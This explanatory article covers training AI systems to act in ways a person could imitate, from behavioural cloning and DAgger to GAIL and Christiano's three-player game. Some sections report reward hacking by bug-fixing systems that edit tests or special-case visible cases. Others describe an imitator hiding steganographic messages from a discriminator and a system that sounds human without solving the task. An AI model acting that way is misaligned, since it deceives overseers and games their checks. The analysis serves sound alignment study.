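# Training AI systems to perform tasks in ways a person could imitate

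## What it means for a person to be able to do the same

Human-imitability is a target for training AI systems. A system meets the target on a task if a person with the same inputs and means of acting could have done the task in the same way. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. People have long practice in judging what other people do, so they may also be able to judge a system that works in human ways. The restriction can also make a system perform worse, since the best way to do a task may be one that no person could follow.

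### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A system that acts has a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains two kinds of feedback that can shape a policy. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. The reward may come from a human judge or from an automatic check, such as unit tests that score a program as correct or incorrect. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task, and the recorded examples, called demonstrations, serve as training data. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation,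 much as an image classifier learns to predict a photograph's label.

Copying people is a common way to train AI systems. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He named reinforcement learning as the most salient exception. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that imitation in machine learning originally meant mimicking humans but now covers learning from any proficient agent, including an algorithm. Good results from imitation learning are therefore evidence about human-imitability only when the expert is a person, or at least works as a person could.

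To measure how far a system has drifted from human behaviour, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the system takes action a with probability p(a) and the person takes it with probability q(a), then

KL(system ‖ person) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

Suppose a programmer who faces a failing test repairs the code 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time. A system that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A system with the programmer's own 90–10 split scores 0. One that always repairs the code scores ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, and one that always edits the test scores ln(1/0.1), about 2.30. If the programmer never edits tests, any system that sometimes does so has an infinite divergence. Swapping the two distributions, so that the person's probabilities are the weights, gives the half-and-half system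 a score of 0.37, and actions that the person never takes no longer make the divergence infinite. A penalty based on the first version is therefore very large for actions the person never takes, but small for a system that favours the person's better habits.

### Could, would, and three neighbouring targets

Human-imitability requires only that a person could do what the system does. A system that always repairs the code meets this definition if the programmer could have repaired it, even if the programmer would not always do so. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, considers the stricter objective of doing "what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think about it". They reasoned that if a system optimised this correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the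 trusted human had had the system's capabilities. But the objective is hard to turn into a score, and a careless version might reward a system for operating on the human's brain to find out what they would have done. Imitation may also be harder than doing the task itself. To copy an engineer who is designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering.

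People easily confuse the target with three others: that a person approves of the result, that a person can check the result, and that the output sounds human. To see how they differ, suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February and an AI system must submit a patch, a change to the code that stops the crash.

Whether a person could do the same thing is a separate question from whether a person would approve of it. A patch that special-cases one date in one year is human-imitable, since a hurried programmer might write it, but the project's maintainers may well refuse it. Conversely, a system might search through millions of candidate programs and return three elegant lines that the maintainers gladly accept, although no person could have found them that way. Taylor and colleagues' agenda treats approval separately, as the objective of doing what a trusted human *would have approved of*.

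Passing a check also doesn't amount to approval. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses unit tests to judge fixes for real software bugs. Its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR cautions that the figure does not establish an upper limit on the systems' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

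Whether a person can check a result is separate from whether a person could have produced it. The three elegant lines may be trivial to check even if a person could not have written them, while plagiarism can be easy to commit and hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that should write original novels but instead copies one, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. Any person could do this, and even a much cleverer overseer could miss it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a similar form of cheating by bug-fixing systems, which search for the exact title of the bug report to find a fix that somebody has already published. A person with a browser could do the same. Human-imitability by itself does not exclude the ways people cheat, which is why the word "trusted" is so important in Taylor and colleagues' version.

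A system could sound human without doing the task. For example, it could submit a patch with tidy comments and a friendly note on how it traced the fault, but fail to fix the crash. Training can produce this result by accident. Taylor and colleagues discuss training a system against a discriminator, a second model that predicts whether an answer came from a person. They warn that if the discriminator can assess grammar but not content, the system will learn to give grammatical answers that may be wrong.

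### Which part of the work, and which person

A person may be able to write the same final patch as an AI system without being able to imitate the actions or reasoning that led to it. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies bug-fixing systems that take up to 80 turns on a hard bug. In each turn, the system writes out some reasoning and then acts, for instance by opening a file or running a test. A system that tries ten thousand random edits until the tests pass may produce an ordinary patch, but nobody could work like that by hand. Even when the actions are ordinary, the reasoning may be in a shorthand that no person would have used or could follow.

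Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis find the same looseness in imitation learning generally, where some tasks require following the expert's exact path and others require only a similar end result. When the concern is harm, the path often matters more, because a system can wipe a database while producing a correct patch.

The comparison also depends on who the person is. In *Against mimicry* (Arbital), an essay from his blog on AI control, Christiano takes the person to be a user who operates the AI by remote control, so the user's commands have exactly the same format as the AI's outputs. If the user knows things that the AI's sensors do not pick up, the AI predicts the user's behaviour as well as it can from its sensor readings. An unaided user would be hopeless at some tasks. For example, robot controllers already make movements that a person at the joystick could not.

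Christiano suggests having the AI imitate a person who has AI help. One system handles basic motions, a person uses it to carry out a complex task, and the record of that work is used to train a second system to combine the motions. In a programming task, the reference person might have a search engine and a coding assistant. A programmer with a script that generates and tests edits could perform the ten thousand tries after all, so whether that system counts as human-imitable depends on which tools are allowed. Allowing more tools lets the AI imitate people doing harder tasks, but the assurance then depends partly on the tools' reliability and less on the person's judgement.

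### What a copy is supposed to prevent

Christiano uses the term "copycat" for a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He writes in the essay on Arbital that its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." Even without a theory of the system's motives, one can be confident that it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place.

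A system that maximises a reward offers no such assurance. It may engage in reward hacking, obtaining a high training score by a route the designers did not intend. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a learner that plays video games for points. If it finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit it and ignore the game. More capable learners find more glitches, so the problem can grow as the system improves.

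In bug-fixing tasks, *The Verification Horizon* records systems retrieving published fixes, altering the tests or their expected outputs, and writing code that recognises the visible test cases by name and treats them specially. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by using two sets of tests for each programming task, one shown to the system and one held back. It takes the gap between the two pass rates as the amount of reward hacking. The visible tests stand in for the reward, and the hidden tests for what the designers wanted.

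A copy of an honest programmer would not tamper with the tests, because the programmer doesn't. This protection depends on how accurate the copy is. Christiano himself judged the copycat seriously flawed, because a machine less skilled than the human has no obviously right way to imitate them. Even for a machine that is skilled enough, accurate copying is harder than behavioural cloning makes it look.

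### Small errors in unfamiliar situations

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model's inputs in use come from the same source as its training examples. This assumption fails for a policy, because its actions affect its later inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can then compound, and that the bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert it imitates grows with the square of the task's length.

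Suppose a task has T steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. The chance of a first mistake over the whole task is at most Tε. After that mistake, the policy may reach situations that its training did not cover, and in the worst case it does badly on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most T · Tε = T²ε. For an 80-step task and a 1% error rate, this comes to 64, compared with the 0.8 mistakes one would expect if a mistake did not affect later steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost of behavioural cloning really does grow with the square of T, though on many tasks mistakes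 do less damage.

The same authors tested the effect in a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert steered, and behavioural cloning learned from the recorded laps. More laps did not help because they all looked alike. The expert never drove at the edge of the track, so none of the laps showed how to recover from there.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), starts with behavioural cloning and then lets the learner drive. For each situation the learner reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken. A new policy trains on these pairs together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the learner no longer fell off the track. In theory the extra cost drops to about uTε, where ε now measures error in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total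 cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a single mistake is fatal, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of behavioural cloning.

DAgger is demanding for the expert, who must keep saying what to do in situations the expert would never have gotten into. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises two further objections to using DAgger with language models that use tools. An action often proves right or wrong only many steps later, so step-by-step correction comes too early, and the method relies completely on the expert even when the expert is wrong.

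Recent experiments on such systems still support the basic diagnosis. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models on bug-fixing with a larger model as the expert. Cloning the expert's successful runs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 22.9%, and a DAgger-style procedure raised it to 27.3%. In situations the learner had reached, the KL divergence between learner and expert fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under cloning and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under the DAgger-style procedure it stayed near 0.10. Lauffer and colleagues, who let the learner begin each task and had the expert take over partway, report relative gains of 14% and 13% over cloning for two sizes of model. In one of their runs, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and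 fixed it.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) tests recovery directly by restarting several trained policies from the same failed histories. The policy trained on a learner's mistakes together with an expert's corrections recovered most often. But all the experts were AI models, so the results bear on how well one policy can copy another and don't establish whether a person could have done what the expert did.

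### How language models combine the two

Developers first pretrain current language models to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection written mostly by people. This amounts to behavioural cloning, with the model imitating the writers. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on worked examples of the tasks they care about, and then apply reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks.

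Li and colleagues describe complementary weaknesses in the later stages. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gives the model feedback on every word, but only in situations the demonstrator reached. Reinforcement learning gives feedback in situations the model itself reaches, but typically as a single number for a whole attempt, so the model gets little guidance on which of its eighty turns went wrong. Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. If the penalty is weak or absent, the model starts close to human writing and moves away from it wherever that increases the reward.

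## Apprenticeship learning and GAIL: an imitator against a discriminator

Behavioural cloning trains the imitator only on situations that the demonstrator visited. Another approach lets the imitator act for itself and trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The imitator earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's, so it can learn by reinforcement learning without a hand-written reward for the task.

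### Matching a driver's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the difficulty of writing a reward for highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else, and although both authors could drive, they doubted that they could state the right weights. They assumed that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s). Here φ(s) lists k features of the situation s, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another, and w holds the weights. The feature expectations of a policy π are the totals it can expect to accumulate:

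μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later steps count for less. The expected total reward of π is then w · μ(π). If the imitator's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its total reward is within ε of the expert's for every w of length at most 1. The true weights are among these, so the imitator can perform about as well as the expert without anyone working out what they are.

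The algorithm takes the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, from the demonstrations and begins with an arbitrary policy. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that separate the expert from every policy found so far by the widest margin t, so that w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) + t for each of those policies.
2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises the reward w · φ(s), and add it to the list.

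Abbeel and Ng point out that the first step is the same computation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the expert from all the earlier policies. The weights therefore act as a discriminator, and the third step trains a policy to be classified with the expert.

Suppose a driver spends 60% of the time in the right lane and never collides. Using shares of time in place of discounted totals, the driver's features are (0.6, 0). The first policy spends 20% of the time in the right lane and 30% in collision, so its features are (0.2, 0.3). The weights that best separate the two are (0.8, −0.6), with a margin of 0.5. The policy that maximises the resulting reward always stays in the right lane and never collides, which gives (1, 0), more time in the right lane than the driver spends. The weights that best separate the driver from both policies are about (−0.35,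 −0.94), with a margin of 0.14. The policy that maximises this new reward avoids both collisions and the right lane, which gives (0, 0). A mixture of 60% the second policy and 40% the third has exactly the driver's averages, so no weights can separate the driver from all three policies, and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm returns a list of all the policies it found. The designer can inspect them and choose one, or the program can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run. In the example, the mixture makes 60% of its trips entirely in the right lane and 40% entirely outside it. If the driver changes lanes on every trip, a passenger could easily tell the mixture from the driver, even though their averages match.

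Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)), and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. The second bound is very loose. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, an ε of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 100,000 demonstrations, but in a grid world with those 64 features, where 30% of moves failed at random, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. A program that repeated the expert's recorded actions, and acted randomly in cells where it had no record, needed far more demonstrations.

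In the driving experiment, the expert was one author, who drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style. In the careful style, both the driver and the chosen policy spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, and the policy was in collision 0.01% of the time. In a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the policy 13.3%, but the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy only 32%. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the algorithm copied each style qualitatively. It copied the dangerous styles as readily as the careful one because the classifier measures only likeness to the driver.

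### A discriminator that can learn any difference

A weighted sum of chosen features cannot detect a difference that the designers left out. In 2014, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, used a neural network as the discriminator, so that it could learn for itself which differences mattered. They worked mainly with images. The imitator G turns random noise z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator D gives the probability that a picture x came from the real data. The two networks play the game

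min over G, max over D: E_data[ ln D(x) ] + E_noise[ ln(1 − D(G(z))) ].

If a picture x has probability p(x) in the real data and q(x) among the imitator's outputs, it contributes p · ln D + q · ln(1 − D) to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) ).

The programmer from the earlier example repairs the code 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time. If the imitator does each half the time, the optimal discriminator gives a repair a 64% chance (0.9/1.4) of being the programmer's and an edited test a 17% chance (0.1/0.6). The imitator can improve its score by repairing more often. Once it repairs 90% of the time, both probabilities are 50%, so the discriminator does no better than chance, and neither player can improve its score alone.

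Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only equilibrium. With the optimal discriminator, the value of the game is −ln 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. That divergence is the average of the KL divergences from p and q to their midpoint. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises rare inhuman actions less than the KL divergence of system from person does. If the programmer never edits tests and the imitator does so 10% of the time, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.036. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same if the programmer edits tests 10% of the time and the imitator never does, so the game penalises an imitator as heavily for dropping a bad habit as for acquiring one. The equilibrium is therefore a stricter target than human-imitability, which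 allows an imitator to drop the habit.

The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every step and that the imitator can adjust its probabilities directly. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover real networks, where training adjusts parameters instead. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the imitator's crude pictures with near certainty, which gives the imitator almost no signal about how to improve. They therefore trained the imitator on a different score with the same equilibrium. They also warn that an imitator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator may keep producing the same few pictures.

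### GAIL: applying the game to behaviour

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the game to policies, and the method goes by the initials GAIL. Its discriminator judges pairs of a situation s and an action a. The distribution it compares is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy produces each pair:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy measure has the expert's policy. But the imitator should not match the recorded state-action pairs exactly, because a finite set of demonstrations omits most of the pairs that the expert would sometimes produce, and the imitator would then never produce them. A neural discriminator can avoid this by scoring similar pairs similarly.

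In GAIL the discriminator's output is high for the imitator, the reverse of the convention for images. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_imitator[ ln D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ ln(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π),

where H(π) measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are and λ sets how much that counts. With λ at zero, the best policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation with several agents, still states GAIL's objective in this form.

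In each round, the imitator acts in the environment and the program records what happens. The discriminator takes a small training step on these records and the expert's. The imitator then takes a reinforcement learning step with −ln D(s, a) as the reward, which makes actions that look like the expert's more probable. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a noisy estimate cannot change the policy too much. If the imitator drifts into situations that the expert never visits, the discriminator can identify it from the situations alone, and training then favours actions that lead back to situations the expert does visit.

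Reinforcement learning also allows the approach to extend to text. The image version passes gradients from the discriminator through the picture, which, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, rules out discrete data. A policy that learns from a score can handle discrete data. Examples include VARL, which rewards outputs for being correct and looking human-made, and Turing-test rewards for language models.

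Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The table gives average scores for some of them, with λ at zero; higher scores are better. Each demonstration lasts about 50 steps.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
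| Humanoid (two-legged walking) | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 4 | −43 | −4.1 | −11 | −67 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert, while behavioural cloning reached 59% of the expert's score with three times as many demonstrations. On Reacher with four demonstrations, behavioural cloning did fairly well but GAIL did worse than a random policy. Ho and Ermon also tested two methods that match hand-chosen features, including Abbeel and Ng's. On Ant, both did worse than a random policy at every number of demonstrations tested.

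GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but requires a lot of practice. Training on Humanoid took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps, while 80 demonstrations contain about 4,000 steps. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning needed to train the expert from the true reward. In a simulator, this practice takes only computing time. On a road or a live computer system, the imitator would be acting in the real setting before it was fully trained.

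The experts in these tests were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained with TRPO. The results show that GAIL can copy a neural network from few examples. They are weaker evidence that it can copy people, because TRPO can very likely reproduce a policy it has already produced, while the imitator may be unable to do the task the way a person does.

### When the imitator cannot match the person

The equilibrium at which the discriminator guesses at chance exists only if the imitator can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the same assumption, because their learner must be able to optimise any weighting of the features as well as the expert does.

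In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from his AI control blog, Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn to. The discriminator may then learn to label any player who collects a star as human. By the formula p/(p+q), this label is certain, because the AI never collects a star and q is therefore zero. An AI trained against this discriminator will keep trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano proposes that the person stop collecting stars, which makes the human a third player in the training game, alongside the imitator and the discriminator.

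An imitator that matches the person's feature expectations exactly does neither better nor worse than the person, because two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total reward under every weighting of the features. Christiano writes that Abbeel and Ng's method can never outperform the expert, and that it reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that a linear classifier can measure. This is true of the final mixture, but individual policies on the list can outperform the expert. In the driving example, the policy that always keeps to the right lane beats the driver if the right lane is what matters, and a designer who inspects the list can choose it. GAIL's imitators also sometimes beat their expert slightly, as on HalfCheetah, where one scored 4,840 with 25 demonstrations. An inexact imitator can do better or worse than the expert, but the objective does not favour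 doing better. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise say that imitation learning does not in general aim to outperform the expert, and treat the methods that do as exceptions.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire restricted the discriminator's choices so that the learner could try to outperform the expert. In their game, one player chooses a policy π to maximise w · (μ(π) − μ_E), and the other chooses non-negative weights w that sum to 1 to minimise it. Copying the expert guarantees a value of zero, so the best policy never does worse than that. Suppose the features are progress along the road and distance from other cars, and the expert scores (0.60, 0.50). A policy that scores (0.70, 0.55) gains at least 0.05 whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng's classifier allows negative weights, so it can penalise the extra progress and would use the same improvement to distinguish the policy from the expert.

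In the abstract of *A Multiplicative Weights Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire claim that their method may find a policy "substantially better than the expert's". The claim depends on three assumptions: the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, the designers know that more of each feature is better, and some policy beats the expert on all of them at once. The advantage disappears if the features are poor. When Ho and Ermon tried this kind of weighting on Humanoid, the imitators scored between 5,096 and 5,412, a little over half the expert's score. Even when the assumptions hold, a person may not be able to imitate the better policy. In driving, for example, it may keep its distance from other cars with reactions that no human driver has, and nothing in the game discourages that.

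### Games that go in circles

Abbeel and Ng's classifier must separate the expert from every earlier policy. If it only had to separate the expert from the latest one, training in the driving example would never end. Against a policy that always uses the right lane, the classifier would penalise the right lane. The imitator would then stop using that lane, so the classifier would reward it, and the imitator would move back. Christiano warns of this loop, in which the discriminator loses every round, in his essay on Arbital.

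He suggests fixing this with multiplicative weights, the technique that Syed and Schapire use. In their setting, the player who sets the weights starts with equal weight on every feature. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the worse the latest policy did on that feature, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weights reflect every round so far, so a single new policy can shift them only slightly. Play may still swing back and forth from round to round, but the average over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

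This argument needs a game in which mixtures of strategies behave simply, which neural networks do not provide. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats that the game converges if both players can update their behaviour directly rather than through a network's parameters. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives no general guarantee for the neural version. It lists practical remedies, including several discriminator steps for each imitator step, alternative scores for the imitator, regularisation and extra-gradient updates, but cautions that none solves the game exactly.

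Extra-gradient updates are one such remedy. Let x be how far the imitator's share of time in the right lane exceeds the driver's, and let y be the classifier's penalty on that lane. The imitator changes x to lower xy, and the classifier changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is where both are zero. If the two move at the same time in steps of 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The pair spirals outwards, and after 200 steps its distance from equilibrium has grown from 0.1 to about 0.27. With extra-gradient updates, each player first predicts where both would land after an ordinary step. It then returns to its starting point and moves in the direction that would have been best from the predicted point. After 200 of these steps, the distance has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.037.

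Researchers often regularise the discriminator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes a change that made training more stable in the Wasserstein GAN, a variant of Goodfellow and colleagues' method. The original version kept the discriminator's parameters within fixed limits. The later one penalises the discriminator if its output changes too sharply when its input changes.

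In imitation learning, GAIL's limit on the size of each policy step already serves a similar purpose. Ho and Ermon also proposed starting the imitator from a behaviourally cloned policy, though mainly to speed up learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that many later methods vary GAIL or reformulate its game to overcome known difficulties, and they review six from 2017 to 2024. One of the six learns from fixed demonstrations without acting in the environment. GAIL is still used as a starting point, and Santana teaches it as one of three foundational methods, alongside behavioural cloning and DAgger.

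### What a discriminator fails to detect

Even when adversarial training is stable, the imitator learns to remove only the differences that its discriminator can detect. For example, Taylor and colleagues' discriminator that can judge only grammar will do no better than chance once the grammar is right. The formula p/(p+q) describes a discriminator with no limits. When a limited discriminator does no better than chance, this means only that it can detect no more differences, as when the lane-averaging classifier could not distinguish trips that no driver would make from real ones.

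Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* illustrates the problem with photographs of cat drawings. A person produces ordinary photographs, and the imitator produces photographs that look the same but carry messages hidden in their fine details (steganography). A discriminator that cannot find the messages gives both kinds the same score, so training does nothing to remove them. A perfect discriminator could tell the two sets apart because their distributions differ, but finding a well-hidden message can be far harder than hiding one.

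A discriminator can also have the opposite weakness and respond to something that a person would ignore. Goodfellow and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network confidently misclassifies because of changes too small for a person to see. They conclude that an imitator might pass a discriminator's test without reproducing any of the qualities that people perceive. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a person would judge the behavior to be human, especially after the imitator has trained against that discriminator.

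The game works much better when answers are easy to check. In an example on the same Arbital page, people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, but the imitator cannot. The discriminator doesn't need to be able to solve the puzzle. It only has to check whether each row, column and box contains every digit once, and a single violation shows that the answer did not come from a person. The designers then learn that the imitation has failed, which is valuable in itself. Whether a discriminator can enforce human-likeness depends on how hard the relevant difference is to detect, which varies by task.

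### Scoring the imitator by likelihood

Alternatively, the imitator can be trained without a discriminator. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person wrote. Arbital calls this "retrodiction" because it measures how probable the person's answer looks in hindsight. Behavioural cloning and the pretraining of language models both work this way.

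Arbital lists the absence of a steganography problem as the main advantage of scoring an imitator by the log probability it assigns to pictures that people really make. Any probability it assigns to pictures with hidden messages leaves less for the real ones. If it reserves 99% for pictures with messages, its average score for a real picture falls by ln 100, or about 4.6, even if nobody finds a message. The protection is weak against rare misbehaviour, because an imitator that reserves only 1% loses about 0.01, which could easily go unnoticed among its other errors. The log score corresponds to the KL divergence weighted by the person's probabilities, which is the more lenient of its two versions.

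Likelihood training also requires the imitator to do more than produce an answer. Suppose a person picks two large secret primes and writes down their product. A program can easily do the same. But to give the right probability to a particular number, it would have to tell whether that number is such a product, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for large numbers. Arbital notes that there is no general guarantee that behaviour which is efficient to imitate is also efficient to model in this way. In the adversarial game, an imitator that can efficiently copy the person can always get a good score by doing so.

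Likelihood scores are also harder to interpret than the discriminator's accuracy, which designers know will fall to chance if the imitator succeeds. The best possible likelihood score depends on how much the person's answers vary, which is usually unknown. A middling score could come from a perfect model of an unpredictable writer or a poor model of a predictable one. An imitator that fails at Sudoku might therefore have an acceptable average score over many kinds of question, even though a discriminator that checked the grids would detect the failure immediately.

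## Christiano's three-player game: a person who adapts to be imitated

Training an imitator against a discriminator works only if the imitator can do what the demonstrator does. For cases where it cannot, Christiano proposed that the demonstrator change how they do the task until the imitator can copy them.

### When the closest copy always fails

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs 10 seconds. It can also imitate the person's failures almost exactly. Christiano points out that under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should fail every time.

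Suppose the robot fails in a share q of trials and stacks slowly in the rest. The person never stacks slowly and the robot never stacks fast, so the two match only when both fail. For a pair of independent trials, the chance of this is 0.05q, which is highest when the robot always fails (q = 1). The table compares this measure with three others.

| Robot's failure rate q | Chance of matching the person | Jensen–Shannon divergence | KL divergence of robot from person | Accuracy of the best discriminator |
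|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.69 | infinite | 100% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.66 | infinite | 97.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.61 | infinite | 97.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.59 | 3.00 | 97.5% |

The KL divergence of robot from person is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. It is finite only at q = 1, where it equals ln(1/0.05), or 3.00. The reverse divergence, which weights by the person's probabilities, is infinite at every q because the robot never stacks fast. The only term in it that the robot can change is 0.05 · ln(0.05/q), which is also lowest at q = 1.

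Plain accuracy behaves differently. It depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

½ · ( 0.95 + |q − 0.05| + (1 − q) ).

This equals 0.95 for every q of at least 0.05. A discriminator that sees one trial at a time, equally often from each party, can then be right in (1 + 0.95)/2 of cases, or 97.5%. A robot that fails 5% of the time, as the person does, is no easier to identify than one that always fails. Christiano writes that constant failure makes the two hardest to distinguish, but for plain accuracy it only ties with every other failure rate of at least 5%. A robot trained on accuracy might learn to stack the blocks, but doing so would not improve its score.

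Now suppose the person deliberately takes 10 seconds in a share s of trials, still fails in 5%, and stacks fast in the rest. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence and both versions of the KL divergence, the robot's best failure rate becomes 0.05/(0.05 + s). The robot should fail and stack slowly in the same ratio as the person does. If the person slows down in only 5% of trials, the best failure rate drops from 100% to 50%. If they slow down in 45% of trials, it drops to 10%. If they stack slowly whenever they succeed, taking 7 more seconds on each pile, it drops to 5%, and the robot can then reproduce their behaviour exactly.

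### The rules of the game

Christiano built this kind of adjustment into a training game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another essay from his AI control blog. The game has three players: Hugh, a person; Arthur, an AI system that is the imitator; and Eva, a second AI system that is the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt some task X, and Eva guesses which of them produced which output. Hugh must always accomplish the task, but within that constraint he tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's. Arthur is trained only to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's.

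Arthur therefore needs no description of the task, and nobody needs a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Christiano's example is writing an explanatory document of a given quality and clarity, which a person can do without being able to define the task formally. But he assumes that Eva can learn to distinguish success from failure.

Hugh and Arthur both benefit when Eva guesses wrongly, so they play as a team. With the score that Goodfellow and colleagues used for images, the game becomes

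min over h and a, max over D: E_h[ ln D ] + E_a[ ln(1 − D) ],

where h is any policy with which Hugh accomplishes the task, a is any policy that Arthur can learn, and D is Eva's estimate that an output came from Hugh. In the two-player game h is fixed, and only the imitator adapts. Here the team chooses both policies to bring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them as low as possible. It can reach zero if there is some successful policy that both can follow.

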